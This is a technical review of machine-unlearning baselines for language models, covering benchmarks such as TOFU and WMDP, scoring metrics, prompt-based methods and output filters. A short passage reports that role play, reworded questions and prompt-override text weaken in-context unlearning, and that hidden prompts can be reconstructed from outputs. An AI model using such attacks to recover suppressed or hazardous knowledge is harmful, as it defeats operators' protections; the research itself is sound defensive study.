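# Comparing baselines for machine unlearning in language models: prompts, filters, gradient methods and preference methods

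## What unlearning asks for and how it is scored

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen some part of its training data. Researchers first pursued it because of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand, with exceptions, that a company erase their personal data. Researchers commonly interpret this as also covering models trained on that data, though that interpretation is still disputed. For large language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of a text, the motives now also include removing copyrighted books and knowledge that could help someone make a weapon.

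Unlike a database, a language model does not store its training data as separate records that can be deleted. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that nobody can find one training example among a model's weights and remove it. A developer can train a new model without the data, but this is too expensive to repeat for every request, so most research on unlearning looks for cheaper methods.

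### The data and the models

The training data $D$ is split into the forget set $D_f$, which the model should forget, and the retain set $D_r = D \setminus D_f$. The original model is trained on all of $D$, and the retrained model is trained only on $D_r$. An unlearning method starts from the original model and the forget set, often with some retain examples. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) defines the goal as a model that behaves like the retrained one.

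"Behaves like" needs a precise definition because training involves chance, and two runs on identical data end in different weights. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, therefore call unlearning exact when the weights it might produce follow the same probability distribution as the weights that retraining might produce. Agreement on a finite list of prompts is not enough to meet this definition. Approximate guarantees relax the condition under stated assumptions. The simple methods for language models come with neither kind of guarantee, so their success has to be tested empirically.

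In practice, the forget and retain sets are also much less clearly defined than the notation suggests. A fact about a famous person, or a skill such as finding software flaws, may come from thousands of documents that nobody has listed. The forget set is then a sample of texts on the subject, the retain set is a sample of other texts, and there is no retrained model to compare with.

### Removal and suppression

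Papers use "unlearning" for two different goals. Removal means the forget set no longer influences the model, so the model matches one that never saw the data. Suppression means the model, or the product around it, does not reveal the information. Bogen and colleagues argue that achieving one goal does not guarantee the other.

Deleting every document that contains a phone number and retraining from scratch is the most complete form of removal, but the new model might still produce that number because it has learned from other documents what phone numbers look like. A filter can block the number before it reaches the user, but it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

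The two goals can require opposite behaviour on the same question. If a retrained model is asked which genre an author writes in, and its training data did not include that author, it may well guess. A model that refuses to discuss the author suppresses the answer but does not match the retrained model, and the refusal may reveal to the user that there was something to hide. A correct guess from the retrained model would count as successful removal but failed suppression.

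Which goal matters depends on whether people can access the model's weights or only its answers. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) assumes a user who sees only a hosted model's answers and asks ordinary questions without trying to break it. Against that user, a good filter protects the data as well as a good change of weights. The paper adds that if the old weights are already public, the data stays exposed whatever the developer does next, and that nobody had conclusively shown fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) to resist recovery of the data better than prompts or filters do. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) takes a stricter view and excludes unlearning through the prompt from its benchmark because it "does not yield any real privacy" in the sense of the right to be forgotten. Both positions are reasonable for the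 cases they address, but the argument from the hosted model fails if the developer releases the weights or a law requires actual deletion.

A method that changes the weights can count as removal or suppression, depending on how methods are classified. *SoK* (2025) classifies them by intent. It puts gradient ascent (training that makes the model worse at predicting the forget set) under removal, and methods that intervene on the input, the hidden states or the output scores under suppression. Bogen and colleagues classify methods by what they can guarantee, which makes most further training of a generative model suppression too.

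### Three test beds

TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs about 200 fictitious authors, 20 for each. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write the pairs from attributes fixed in advance, such as birthplace, birth year, genre and the parents' professions. A trial run without those attributes produced mostly authors born in the 1970s, with "echoes" and "whispers" in their book titles. The original model is an existing model fine-tuned on all 4,000 pairs. Because the authors are fictitious, it can only have learned about them from this fine-tuning.

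TOFU has three splits, which forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). Retraining is practical here because it takes only a fresh fine-tuning run on the remaining authors. Two further question sets, on real authors and general world facts, measure how much unlearning damages knowledge outside the forget set. Maini and colleagues concede that the benchmark covers only facts learned in fine-tuning, not in the far larger pretraining stage. TOFU also reuses training questions as test questions, so *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025), a shared code base for unlearning experiments, uses paraphrased questions instead.

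*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) tests the unlearning of hazardous knowledge. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, consists of multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote the questions about precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, so that the test would not itself publish dangerous instructions. Li and colleagues count 4,157 questions, while Dorna and colleagues give 3,668. Each question has four options, so guessing yields 25% accuracy. A good method lowers accuracy towards that level while maintaining scores on MMLU (academic multiple-choice questions) and MT-Bench (multi-turn conversation).

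In their WMDP experiments, Li and colleagues used biology papers and GitHub documents as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. They deliberately kept the test questions out of training because they wanted methods that generalise from a limited sample to a whole field. They ran unlearning only for biology and cybersecurity because they were unsure that the benefit in chemistry would outweigh the loss of general ability. TOFU measures how close the unlearned model is to one trained without the data, but WMDP provides no such model for comparison, a difference that *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) also points out.

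The oldest test bed concerns the Harry Potter novels. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) wanted to imitate the effect of retraining Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, without the books. They had no access to Llama's training data, so they could score only the model's output. Many of their 300 test prompts are openings for the model to continue, which GPT-4 wrote from random passages of the books, although Thaker and colleagues call the prompts questions.

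GPT-4 then sorts each reply into one of four categories: it contains details unique to the books, such as the names Ron and Hermione; it brings up wizards or fantasy without a hint from the prompt; it might be a lucky guess; or it shows no familiarity. Only the first two categories count toward the familiarity score, with weights of 5 and 1. The score depends on GPT-4's accuracy, and Eldan and Russinovich found GPT-4 inaccurate enough that they checked their final model's completions by hand. A second score uses 30 prompts and adds up the probability that the model gives to next tokens specific to the books. They measure general ability with common benchmarks such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

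### Truth ratio

TOFU's scores need more explanation, because most comparisons between methods rely on them. The basic quantity is the truth ratio, which compares how likely the model finds wrong answers with how likely it finds the right one. Fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data, so Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase of the right answer, $\tilde{a}$, and a set $A$ of five wrong answers in the same format. For a question $q$,

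$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{\hat{a}\in A} P(\hat{a}\mid q)^{1/|\hat{a}|}}{P(\tilde{a}\mid q)^{1/|\tilde{a}|}}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in an answer. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into a typical probability per token, so that long answers are not at a disadvantage.

One of TOFU's questions is which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong one is romance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the paraphrased right answer has ten tokens and a total probability of 0.028. Taking the tenth root to adjust for length gives 0.70. Suppose the five wrong answers, adjusted the same way, come to 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. Their mean is 0.40, so the truth ratio is 0.40 / 0.70 = 0.57, and the right answer is more probable than the average wrong one. If unlearning lowers the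 right answer to 0.42 and leaves the wrong ones unchanged, the ratio rises to 0.95, and the two are almost equally probable. A ratio well above 1 would mean that the model now gives the wrong answers a higher probability than the right one, which would not be expected of a model that was never trained on the author.

The scale is more compressed than it looks because right and wrong answers share most of their words. If two ten-token answers differ only in the last token, and the model gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.01, the ratio is still $(0.01/0.9)^{1/10}$, or about 0.64.

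Papers also calculate the truth ratio differently. *Replay What Matters* (2026) uses a geometric mean for the wrong answers, while Maini and colleagues use an arithmetic mean. This changes the example's value from 0.57 to 0.56. Dorna and colleagues divide the probability of the right answer by the sum of the right and wrong probabilities. Their version gives 0.64 for the same inputs, and a higher value means more knowledge. According to *GROM* (2026), the evaluation code averages the smaller of $R$ and $1/R$ on the forget set, so a ratio of 1.25 is counted as 0.80. Truth ratios from different papers may therefore measure different things, and higher values may even have opposite meanings.

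### Forget quality

Forget quality applies the truth ratio to the goal of removal. The tester computes it for every forget question, once with the unlearned model and once with the retrained model, and asks whether the two collections of numbers could come from the same distribution. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test answers this from the largest vertical gap between the two cumulative curves,

$$D_{n,m} = \sup_x |F_U(x) - F_R(x)|$$

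where $F_U(x)$ and $F_R(x)$ are the shares of questions with a truth ratio of at most $x$ under the unlearned and the retrained model, and $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of questions. Forget quality is the p-value of the test. Solving the formula that Maini and colleagues give for it yields

$$p = 2\exp\left(-2D_{n,m}^2\,\frac{nm}{n+m}\right)$$

with 1 as the upper limit. With 400 questions on each side, a gap of 0.05 gives a p-value of 0.74 and a gap of 0.10 gives 0.04 (the same gap gives a different p-value for a smaller forget set).

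A high p-value is the desired result here, unlike in most of science, because it means the test does not distinguish the unlearned model from the retrained one. Maini and colleagues use the usual threshold of 0.05. On the split that forgets 20 authors, the original model, before any unlearning, scores about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, which corresponds to a gap of roughly a third. They chose the truth ratio over plain probability for this test because two models that never saw the forget set can assign its answers different probabilities if they were trained with different random seeds.

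A model reduced to gibberish can still score high on forget quality. It may give right and wrong answers the same tiny probability, so its truth ratios can resemble those of the retrained model. Maini and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and use a second measure to detect such models.

### Model utility

The model utility axis combines nine scores, three on each of the retain, real authors and world facts question sets.

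- Probability is the length-adjusted probability of the right answer on the retain set. On the other two sets it is the right answer's share of the probability given to all the listed options.
- ROUGE-L recall is the share of the reference answer that reappears, in the same order, in what the model writes.
- The truth ratio enters as $\max(0, 1 - R_{\text{truth}})$, so that higher is better.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of the nine scores $s_i$,

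$$MU = \frac{9}{\sum_{i=1}^{9} 1/s_i}$$

which punishes a single failure heavily. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.72 and a harmonic mean of 0.45. An undamaged model does not reach 1 either: the truth ratio of 0.57 in the example contributes only 0.43. The sensible yardstick is the utility of the original model.

### Baselines and the families of methods

A baseline is a simple method that a more elaborate one should beat to justify its added complexity. Zhang and colleagues treat gradient ascent as a baseline, and Maini and colleagues offered four methods that change the weights, which they admitted were weak, as starting points for others to improve on. Thaker and colleagues argue for even simpler baselines: a sentence in the prompt or a filter on the answers. These also test the benchmark. If a keyword filter scores well without changing any weights, that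 score cannot be evidence that information was removed from the model.

The table lists the families. "Traffic" means the text that passes between the user and the model. "Loss" measures how badly a model predicts a text, and ordinary training lowers it. A "frozen copy" is an unchanged copy of the original model.

| Family | What the developer does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Tells the model to answer as if it did not know the subject | The prompt |
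| In-context unlearning (ICUL) | Puts forget examples with wrong answers, then other examples with correct answers, before the question | The prompt |
| Filter | Runs a separate check that blocks or changes questions or answers about the forget set | The traffic |
| Gradient ascent | Raises the loss on the forget set | The weights |
| Gradient difference | Adds ordinary training on the retain set to gradient ascent | The weights |
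| KL minimisation | Adds to gradient ascent a penalty for departing from the frozen copy's predictions on the retain set | The weights |
| Refusal training | Trains the model to answer "I don't know" on the forget set | The weights |
| Direct preference optimization (DPO) | Raises a preferred answer, such as a refusal, relative to the forget-set answer, measuring both against the frozen copy | The weights |
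| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | Uses the DPO loss with only the rejected answer | The weights |

Methods that use no gradient steps, such as an instruction or a keyword filter, are training-free. A filter that relies on a specially trained classifier does not count as training-free, even though the main model is unchanged.

A method's name does not always identify the procedure a paper used. Maini and colleagues call refusal training "preference optimization", although its loss does not compare pairs of answers. They also tried the actual DPO loss and found it unstable. According to Dorna and colleagues, NPO is formulated differently in the code for TOFU and the code for MUSE, a benchmark built on news articles and books.

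## Unlearning through the prompt: instructions, examples and learned prompts

The easiest way to attempt unlearning is to instruct the model to act as if it did not know a subject. A company that hosts a language model can put this instruction before every user's question. Researchers have also tried prompts made of mislabelled examples, trained vectors, or rules written by another model. These methods do not change the model's weights, so they can at most suppress its knowledge.

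### A plain instruction

Thaker and colleagues tried the plain instruction on the Harry Potter test. Their prefix tells the model that it is supposed to unlearn the series, should answer "as if you never knew about it", and should not tell anyone it has unlearned anything. They put the same prefix before all 300 test prompts on each of five models and graded the replies with Eldan and Russinovich's familiarity score.

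On Llama-2-7B, the prefix halved the familiarity score. Eldan and Russinovich's fine-tuning lowered it further on the same model after only 20 training steps. The prefix had a stronger effect on larger models. With it, Llama-2-13B scored below the 7B model fine-tuned for 20 steps, and GPT-4 scored below every Llama-2 model, including the fine-tuned ones. Thaker and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at following the instruction. They concede that a prompted large model and a fine-tuned small one are not directly comparable. GPT-4 was also the grader, so it graded its own replies.

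One prompt in the paper's samples describes a potion that gives the drinker another person's appearance and leaves the name blank. Llama-2-7B first denies any knowledge of it, then names Polyjuice Potion. GPT-4's replies that were scored as successful mostly state that it has no information about the subject of the prompt, such as the Hogwarts headmaster. All three of its printed failures come from prompts that contain no name from the books, such as one about an owl that brings a boy an invitation to a school. Six samples are weak evidence, but they suggest that the instruction works best when the prompt contains a name from the books. Even the successful replies are suppression, since a model that had never been trained on the books would simply continue the sentence.

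The prefix also lowered accuracy on some general benchmarks. In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible of four continuations of an everyday scene. Llama-2-7B's accuracy fell from 0.577 to 0.189 with the prefix, but only to 0.557 after 120 steps of fine-tuning. Blind guessing would score 0.25, so the prefix seems to have pushed the model towards wrong endings. Accuracy on ARC-easy, a set of school science questions, fell from 0.744 to 0.639 with the prefix, but two other benchmarks hardly changed. Thaker and colleagues ran these checks only on the 7B model, so the results don't show whether GPT-4's better familiarity score came with a similar loss of accuracy.

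Thaker and colleagues report that a one-line instruction prefix did not change the fine-tuned model's responses on TOFU. On WMDP, a one-sentence prefix lowered accuracy but left it well above chance.

It is not known why an instruction works for a famous series but not for TOFU's invented authors. One possible explanation is that fine-tuning on thousands of bare question-answer pairs teaches the model to recite the stored answer whatever comes before the question. This is consistent with the fine-tuned model usually repeating the training answers word for word. Another is that pretraining links "Harry Potter" to many names and scenes, so those two words are enough to identify what the model should avoid, whereas TOFU supplies only 20 questions on each author. This second explanation seems weaker because nearly every TOFU question contains the author's name. Mixing ordinary instruction-following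 data into the fine-tuning would help to separate the two. If the instruction then began to work, that would support the first explanation.

*Forget to Know, Remember to Use* (Peng, Afshar and colleagues, 2026) argues that prompts for unlearning tend to suit one scenario and may not carry over to others. The contrast between the Harry Potter and TOFU results supports this criticism.

### In-context unlearning

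A language model can often pick up a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2024), in *In-Context Unlearning*, use it to undo the effect of particular training examples. Their method, ICUL, applies to a model that someone has fine-tuned to label texts or answer questions, and it builds the prompt in three steps:

1. Take the $K$ examples to forget and give each one a randomly chosen label that differs from its true label.
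2. Add $L$ other training examples with their correct labels.
3. Add the user's query and let the model predict the next token.

Suppose the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, and the operator wants it to forget two of them. With $K = 2$, $L = 4$ and invented reviews, the full prompt would be:

```
a tender, unhurried film about two brothers negative
the plot collapses under its own twists positive
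a sharp script and an even sharper cast positive
two hours of noise and very little else negative
funny, warm and beautifully shot positive
the lead actor seems half asleep negative
a tender, unhurried film about two brothers
```

The first two lines are the forget examples with their labels reversed, and the next four are correctly labelled. The last line is the query, which here repeats a forgotten review, as it would in a test of unlearning. The same six lines would precede any other query. For question answering, the method replaces the forget examples' answers with random answers from elsewhere in the dataset.

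A model that had never seen this review would probably still answer "positive", only with less confidence, because it would have learned from thousands of other reviews what praise looks like. ICUL therefore has to lower the model's confidence to about that level, not make it call the review negative. The reversed labels lower the confidence, and the correct examples keep it from falling too far.

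To check whether the amount is right, Pawelczyk and colleagues adapted a membership test, which tries to tell from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. Their version, LiRA-Forget, asks whether an unlearned model can be told apart from one that never saw the forget set. They fine-tune ten models on random subsets of the data, arranged so that half of the models have seen a given forget set and half have not. They apply the unlearning method to the first half. The second half stands in for the retrained model. Next they record how confident each model is in the true labels of the forget examples, and fit a bell curve to the values from each half. For a new model with confidence $c(x,y)$ in label $y$ for text $x$, the test computes

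$$\hat{\Lambda} = \frac{\prod_{(x,y)\in D_f} p_U\big(c(x,y)\big)}{\prod_{(x,y)\in D_f} p_R\big(c(x,y)\big)}$$

where $p_U$ is the curve for the unlearned models and $p_R$ the curve for the models that never saw the forget set. A high ratio means that the model looks as though it was trained on the examples and then unlearned them. If unlearning has worked perfectly, the two curves coincide and the test can only guess. The reported score is the share of unlearned cases that the test catches when it is set to raise a false alarm in 1% of the others. Guessing scores 1%, so lower is better down to that level.

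In their main experiments, Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned Bloom, a family of open multilingual models, on samples of 25,000 texts such as film reviews, product reviews and news articles, then deleted 1, 5, 10 or 20 examples at a time. On the Bloom model with 1.1 billion parameters, ICUL scored better than gradient ascent on LiRA-Forget in 14 of 16 combinations of dataset and number of deletions, and it needed less than half the GPU memory in a comparison on Llama-2-7B. ICUL also did better on larger models. With 10 deletions on film reviews, its improvement over no unlearning rose from 42% on the smallest Bloom model to 54% on one with 7.1 billion parameters.

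The gradient ascent baseline was weak, however. It processed the forget examples one after another and had no term to protect other knowledge. At 5 and 10 deletions, it left the examples easier to detect than if they had not been unlearned at all. It kept better test accuracy than ICUL when there were few deletions but lost much of it at 20, where ICUL's accuracy stayed roughly level. The reported results use the best of three context lengths for ICUL and the best of four learning rates for gradient ascent. They are good evidence that a prompt can compete with plain gradient ascent on small deletions, but the experiment did not include gradient difference or the preference losses.

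Question answering was harder. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, 5 deletions lowered accuracy from 72.0% to 68.7%, and 10 deletions lowered it from 72.2% to 60.3%. The detection rate at 10 deletions fell from 2.47% to 1.40%, closing nearly three quarters of its gap to random guessing. The test detected only about one training example in forty before unlearning, so that gap was small to begin with. A stronger test might have detected more examples both before and after unlearning.

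Three ablations on film reviews, each with a single deletion, show which parts of the prompt matter:

- **True label.** When the forget example kept its true label, the models were much easier to tell from those that had never seen it. Merely showing the example is not enough.
- **Random example.** When a random training example with a changed label replaced the forget example, the result was again clearly worse at low false-alarm rates. The prompt has to contain the very text that the model should forget.
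- **Context length.** With only two correct examples, the changed label pushed confidence down too far. The test then separated the models better than it did with no unlearning at all (an area under the curve of 0.67 against 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing). Four or six correct examples worked best.

These results may also help explain why the TOFU instruction failed. The Bloom models had been fine-tuned on lines of text followed by a label, and ICUL's prompt uses the same format. A fine-tuned model may respond more readily to a prompt that looks like its training data than to an instruction in ordinary prose, though nobody has compared the two directly for unlearning.

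ICUL's prompt grows with every deletion, so each query takes longer. Pawelczyk and colleagues consider the method infeasible for large deletion requests. They also leave open whether it can work for open-ended text, where there is no single label to change.

### Soft prompts

A model first turns each token of a prompt into a vector, called an embedding. An ordinary prompt can use only the vectors that belong to real tokens. A soft prompt is a short series of vectors that match no actual words, which training adjusts until they steer the model as desired. Bhaila, Van and Wu (2024) applied soft prompts to unlearning in *Soft Prompting for Unlearning in Large Language Models* and called the method SPUL.

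SPUL places $p$ trainable vectors $\phi = (\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_p)$ before the embeddings of the user's text and trains them with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_f + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_r + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{kl}$$

The forget loss $\mathcal{L}_f$ is low when the model answers a forget example with a generic word such as "neutral" or "unknown", drawn at random from a fixed list. The retain loss $\mathcal{L}_r$ is low when the model still gives the true label on the retain set. The last term, $\mathcal{L}_{kl}$, penalises differences between the model's predictions on the retain set with and without the soft prompt. The weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between forgetting and protecting the retain set. Each training step backpropagates the error through the whole model but updates only $\phi$.

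SPUL is a prompt method that requires training. With 30 prompt vectors on Llama-2-7B, it trains about 1.2 million parameters and leaves the model's 6.7 billion unchanged. One pass through the data still takes about as long as with gradient difference, because both methods run the computation through the full model. SPUL also needs access to the model's gradients, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have.

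Bhaila and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on film reviews, then used SPUL to make it forget the reviews that mention certain people. Accuracy on those reviews fell from 99.7% to 13.0%, while accuracy on the retain set fell from 99.9% to 99.2%. Gradient difference did almost as well, with 13.8% and 97.2%. On longer reviews from Yelp, SPUL forgot more than gradient difference (55.0% accuracy on the forget set against 79.7%) but retained less (89.7% against 99.2%). These figures come from single runs.

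Bhaila and colleagues treat lower accuracy on the forget set as better, which is a different goal from ICUL's. A model retrained without the reviews would probably still label most of them correctly, since the fine-tuned model scored about 96% on reviews outside its training data. An accuracy of 13% is therefore a sign of suppression. The same problem affects their third experiment, in which the model had to forget WMDP questions. SPUL brought accuracy down to 5.4%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model now answers with words that are not among the options. Gradient difference ended at 27.2%, very close to Llama-2-7B's accuracy before it was fine-tuned on the questions (26.8%). If the goal is removal, gradient difference gave the better result here, although the paper ranks SPUL higher.

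There also seems to be a limit to how much a fixed prompt can make a model forget, whether the prompt consists of examples or vectors. *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) found that both ICUL and SPUL get substantially worse on TOFU as the forget set grows.

### Prompts that change with the question

The experiments with instructions, ICUL and SPUL above date from 2024 or earlier and used models that are now old. These methods are now used mainly for comparison. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), for example, includes plain prompting and ICUL among its baselines. Most newer prompt-based methods choose or write the prompt text separately for each question.

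*CAP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model with 0.6 billion parameters to write a short prefix for every query. During training, a frozen Llama-2-7B answers each query with the prefix in place. The small model earns a reward when answers to forget questions differ from their reference answers and when answers to other questions match theirs. Because the prefix is ordinary text, the operator can add it to queries for any other model, including one whose weights and gradients the operator cannot access. A maximum prefix length of 16 tokens worked better than 8 or 32.

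Their comparison also retests the older methods on stronger models. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Unlearning should lower WMDP accuracy towards 25 and leave MMLU accuracy unchanged.

| | GPT-4.1: WMDP biology | GPT-4.1: WMDP cyber | GPT-4.1: MMLU | DeepSeek-V3: WMDP biology | DeepSeek-V3: WMDP cyber | DeepSeek-V3: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 88.8 | 66.5 | 84.7 | 83.6 | 67.5 | 84.5 |
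| Plain instruction | 85.0 | 66.1 | 80.1 | 68.4 | 58.7 | 79.8 |
| ICUL | 38.6 | 24.6 | 81.5 | 33.2 | 23.3 | 79.9 |
| CAP | 35.9 | 29.1 | 80.6 | 30.3 | 32.6 | 82.4 |

The plain instruction did almost nothing on GPT-4.1, where it lowered accuracy more on MMLU than on the hazardous questions. This limits the conclusion, drawn from the Harry Potter test, that instructions work better on more capable models. Perhaps even a capable model can follow such an instruction only when the subject is clearly bounded, and questions about "hazardous knowledge" contain no name that identifies them.

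ICUL, by contrast, does surprisingly well on these multiple-choice questions. CAP beats it by about three points in biology but loses to it in cybersecurity. ICUL falls well behind CAP on RWKU, a benchmark of open questions about real-world knowledge, where Wang and colleagues measure how closely the model's answer resembles the reference. On GPT-4.1, that similarity fell from 87.6 to 36.7 with ICUL and to 7.5 with CAP. This seems to justify Pawelczyk and colleagues' doubts about open-ended text.

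*ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) replaces the forget examples with written rules. The system groups the forget set into clusters of similar texts and has a language model summarise each cluster as a one-sentence description of what to refuse. It then discards the texts and keeps the rules and cluster centres. When a query arrives, the system measures its distance from the nearest centres. If the query is far away, the model answers as usual. If it is close, the system adds the few most relevant rules to the prompt. The model then simultaneously returns a verdict on whether a rule applies and an answer written as if there were no rules. The user sees the answer only if no rule applies. Pan and Wang chose this design because the model did worse at both tasks when asked to judge first and answer second.

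On Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, this lowered accuracy on WMDP biology from 79.6% to 28.9%, and MMLU only from 74.7% to 73.3%. The system refused 91% of the biology questions, so its accuracy there could not have exceeded 9% if refusals had counted as wrong. The scoring must have credited refusals at roughly the rate of guessing. Pan and Wang also tested five methods that change the weights, and all five lowered MMLU accuracy more. With gradient ascent and NPO, it fell to about 25%, the level of guessing. O³, a method designed for deletion requests that arrive one after another, came closest to the rules. It scored 61.9% on MMLU and lowered biology accuracy to 25.6%, slightly further than the rules did.

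In an ablation on Llama-3-8B, Pan and Wang switched off the distance check so that the system applied the rules to every query. It did this in a separate refusal step before answering. The share of harmless MMLU questions it refused rose from 3% to 27%. An instruction that is always present can spoil answers to unrelated questions, as the Harry Potter prefix did on HellaSwag, and much of the benefit of the newer methods may come from leaving most queries alone.

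Sanyal and Mandal (2025), in *Agents Are All You Need for LLM Unlearning*, unlearn by running four language-model agents at answer time, without updating any weights. They tested the system on up to 1,000 unlearning targets, compared with 20 deletions for ICUL, though targets and deletions are different units. The extra agents add computation to every answer.

### What a prompt takes for granted

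Prompt-based unlearning works only while the operator controls the model's input, because removing the prefix brings the old answers back. Wang and colleagues list this reversibility as an advantage of CAP, and it is useful to an operator who may later want to restore a subject.

The prompt also has to keep working when a user tries to defeat it. Thaker and colleagues tested only ordinary questions and warn that prompts may be especially vulnerable to adversarial ones. Wang and colleagues tried such attacks on ICUL, including role play, reworded questions and text meant to override the prompt, and found that they weakened its forgetting. They suggest this happened because ICUL's examples cover only the forget set as written and give the model no guidance on disguised versions.

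ICUL also requires the prompt to contain the text to be forgotten, as the ablation with the random example showed. An operator asked to delete a person's record would have to keep that record, with only its label changed, and send it to the model with every query from every user. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge the danger, since attackers can sometimes reconstruct a hidden prompt from a model's outputs. Written rules reduce this risk. Pan and Wang argue that nobody can recover the original texts from the rules and cluster centres, although a leaked rule would still reveal what subject the operator is hiding.

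Pawelczyk and colleagues present ICUL as a patch until the operator can update the model or deploy a retrained version. Thaker and colleagues likewise suggest prompting as a temporary measure for hosted models.

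## Filters on questions and answers

A filter can check the question before the model processes it (an input filter) or the answer before the user receives it (an output filter). If the filter finds a match, the system may send a fixed refusal, scramble the question or add an instruction to it. Other questions and answers go through unchanged.

Suppose an operator has to hide information about Carmen Montenegro, the invented TOFU author, and a user asks which genre she mostly writes in. An input filter that searches for her name finds it in the question, and the system refuses without running the model. With an output filter, the model writes an answer, for example "Carmen Montenegro mostly writes historical fiction", and the filter finds the name and replaces the answer with a refusal.

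One of TOFU's questions asks for the full name of an author born in Kuwait City on a certain date. A search for author names finds nothing in the question but finds "Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" in the answer. If a question names the author Montenegro and the model replies "She mostly writes historical fiction", the search finds a name only in the question. Searching both the question and the answer covers both cases but adds work to every query.

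### Recognising a forgotten author

Thaker and colleagues put output filters behind a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on all 200 TOFU authors. A match triggered a fixed refusal. They compared three kinds of filter:

- **Keyword search.** The filter looks for the names of the forgotten authors.
- **Yes/no question.** A second language model receives the text and the list of names, and replies with one word on whether the text contains information about any of them. Thaker and colleagues tried GPT-4 and a Llama-2-7B without any TOFU training.
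- **Trained classifier.** A single added layer converts Llama-2-7B's internal representation of the text into a verdict. Training adjusts only this layer, separately for each forget set.

Each pair in the table shows the share of forget questions that the system refused, then the share of other questions that it still answered correctly. The last two columns convert the rates for the 10% split into approximate numbers of questions.

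| Filter | 1% split | 5% split | 10% split | Forget questions let through (of 400) | Other questions spoiled (of 3,600) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, yes/no | 0.95 / 0.998 | 0.975 / 0.996 | 0.922 / 0.995 | 31 | 18 |
| Llama-2-7B, yes/no | 0.825 / 0.753 | 0.995 / 0.099 | 0.925 / 0.212 | 30 | 2,840 |
| Llama-2-7B, trained classifier | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.97 / 0.93 | 12 | 250 |
| Keyword search | 1.0 / 1.0 | 0.94 / 1.0 | 0.92 / 1.0 | 32 | 0 |

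GPT-4 and the untrained Llama-2-7B missed almost the same number of forget questions at the 10% split, but Llama-2-7B also blocked nearly four fifths of the answers it should have let through. Llama-2-7B performed much better with two names on its list than with ten or twenty. But it performed worse with ten names than with twenty, so the length of the list can't fully explain the results. Thaker and colleagues suggest that the particular names may matter too.

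GPT-4 wrote the TOFU data, which may make it an unusually good judge of that data. A hospital that wants to protect patient records might not be able to send them to an outside company's model. The trained classifier avoids this problem because it runs on a single local GPU.

Keyword search did so well because nearly every TOFU question names exactly one author, and most of the answers repeat the name. Matching the name is therefore usually enough to tell whether a question belongs to the forget set. The search presumably missed answers that used only a pronoun. It easily beat the other filters on the retain questions, but the trained classifier caught more forget questions at the 5% and 10% splits. Thaker and colleagues write that keyword search easily beat the other filters, without limiting the claim to retain questions.

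Thaker and colleagues don't expect keyword search to work well in general, since real people share names, use nicknames and appear in other people's biographies. They treat the result mainly as a warning about the benchmark, and recommend test data with less trivial connections between the examples. They also found that the truth ratio can become undefined under a keyword filter, because blocking the right answer gives it a probability of zero.

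Pan and Wang repeated the comparison with filters that check the user's question. This time, Llama-2-7B as a yes/no filter flagged too few questions instead of too many. At the 10% split, it flagged only 18% of the forget questions and 1.8% of the others, while the newer Llama-3-8B flagged 51% and 15%. The same small model can apparently flag nearly everything or almost nothing, depending on the prompt's wording and the text it judges, so Thaker and colleagues' result for an untrained Llama-2-7B is weak evidence about yes/no filters in general.

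The trained classifier made no mistakes on this split, which Pan and Wang attribute partly to overfitting, since it had trained on labelled forget and retain data. It still caught 92% of the forget questions after paraphrasing, but only 49% after translation into French, 11.5% into Portuguese and 11.3% into Russian. Portuguese normally leaves a name such as Carmen Montenegro unchanged, so the classifier must have relied on more than names. A keyword search would probably have done better on the Portuguese questions.

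Pan and Wang's own filter applies the written refusal rules described in the previous section, but in a separate call before the model answers. It flagged 92% to 95% of the forget questions in all three languages, and at most 5% of other questions. Pan and Wang credit these results to the multilingual embedding model that measures how close a question is to the forgotten topics.

### Why multiple-choice answers defeat an output filter

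The answer to each WMDP question is one of four letters. An output filter can't determine the question's topic from a letter alone, so Thaker and colleagues moved the filter to the input.

Their system asks Llama-2-7B whether the question concerns topics such as biology or computer science. If it does, the system asks whether the question would suit a general college exam in those subjects. If the answer is no, the system adds an instruction to give a random incorrect answer. Without the topic check, the filter would also reject a history question, since that wouldn't suit a biology exam either.

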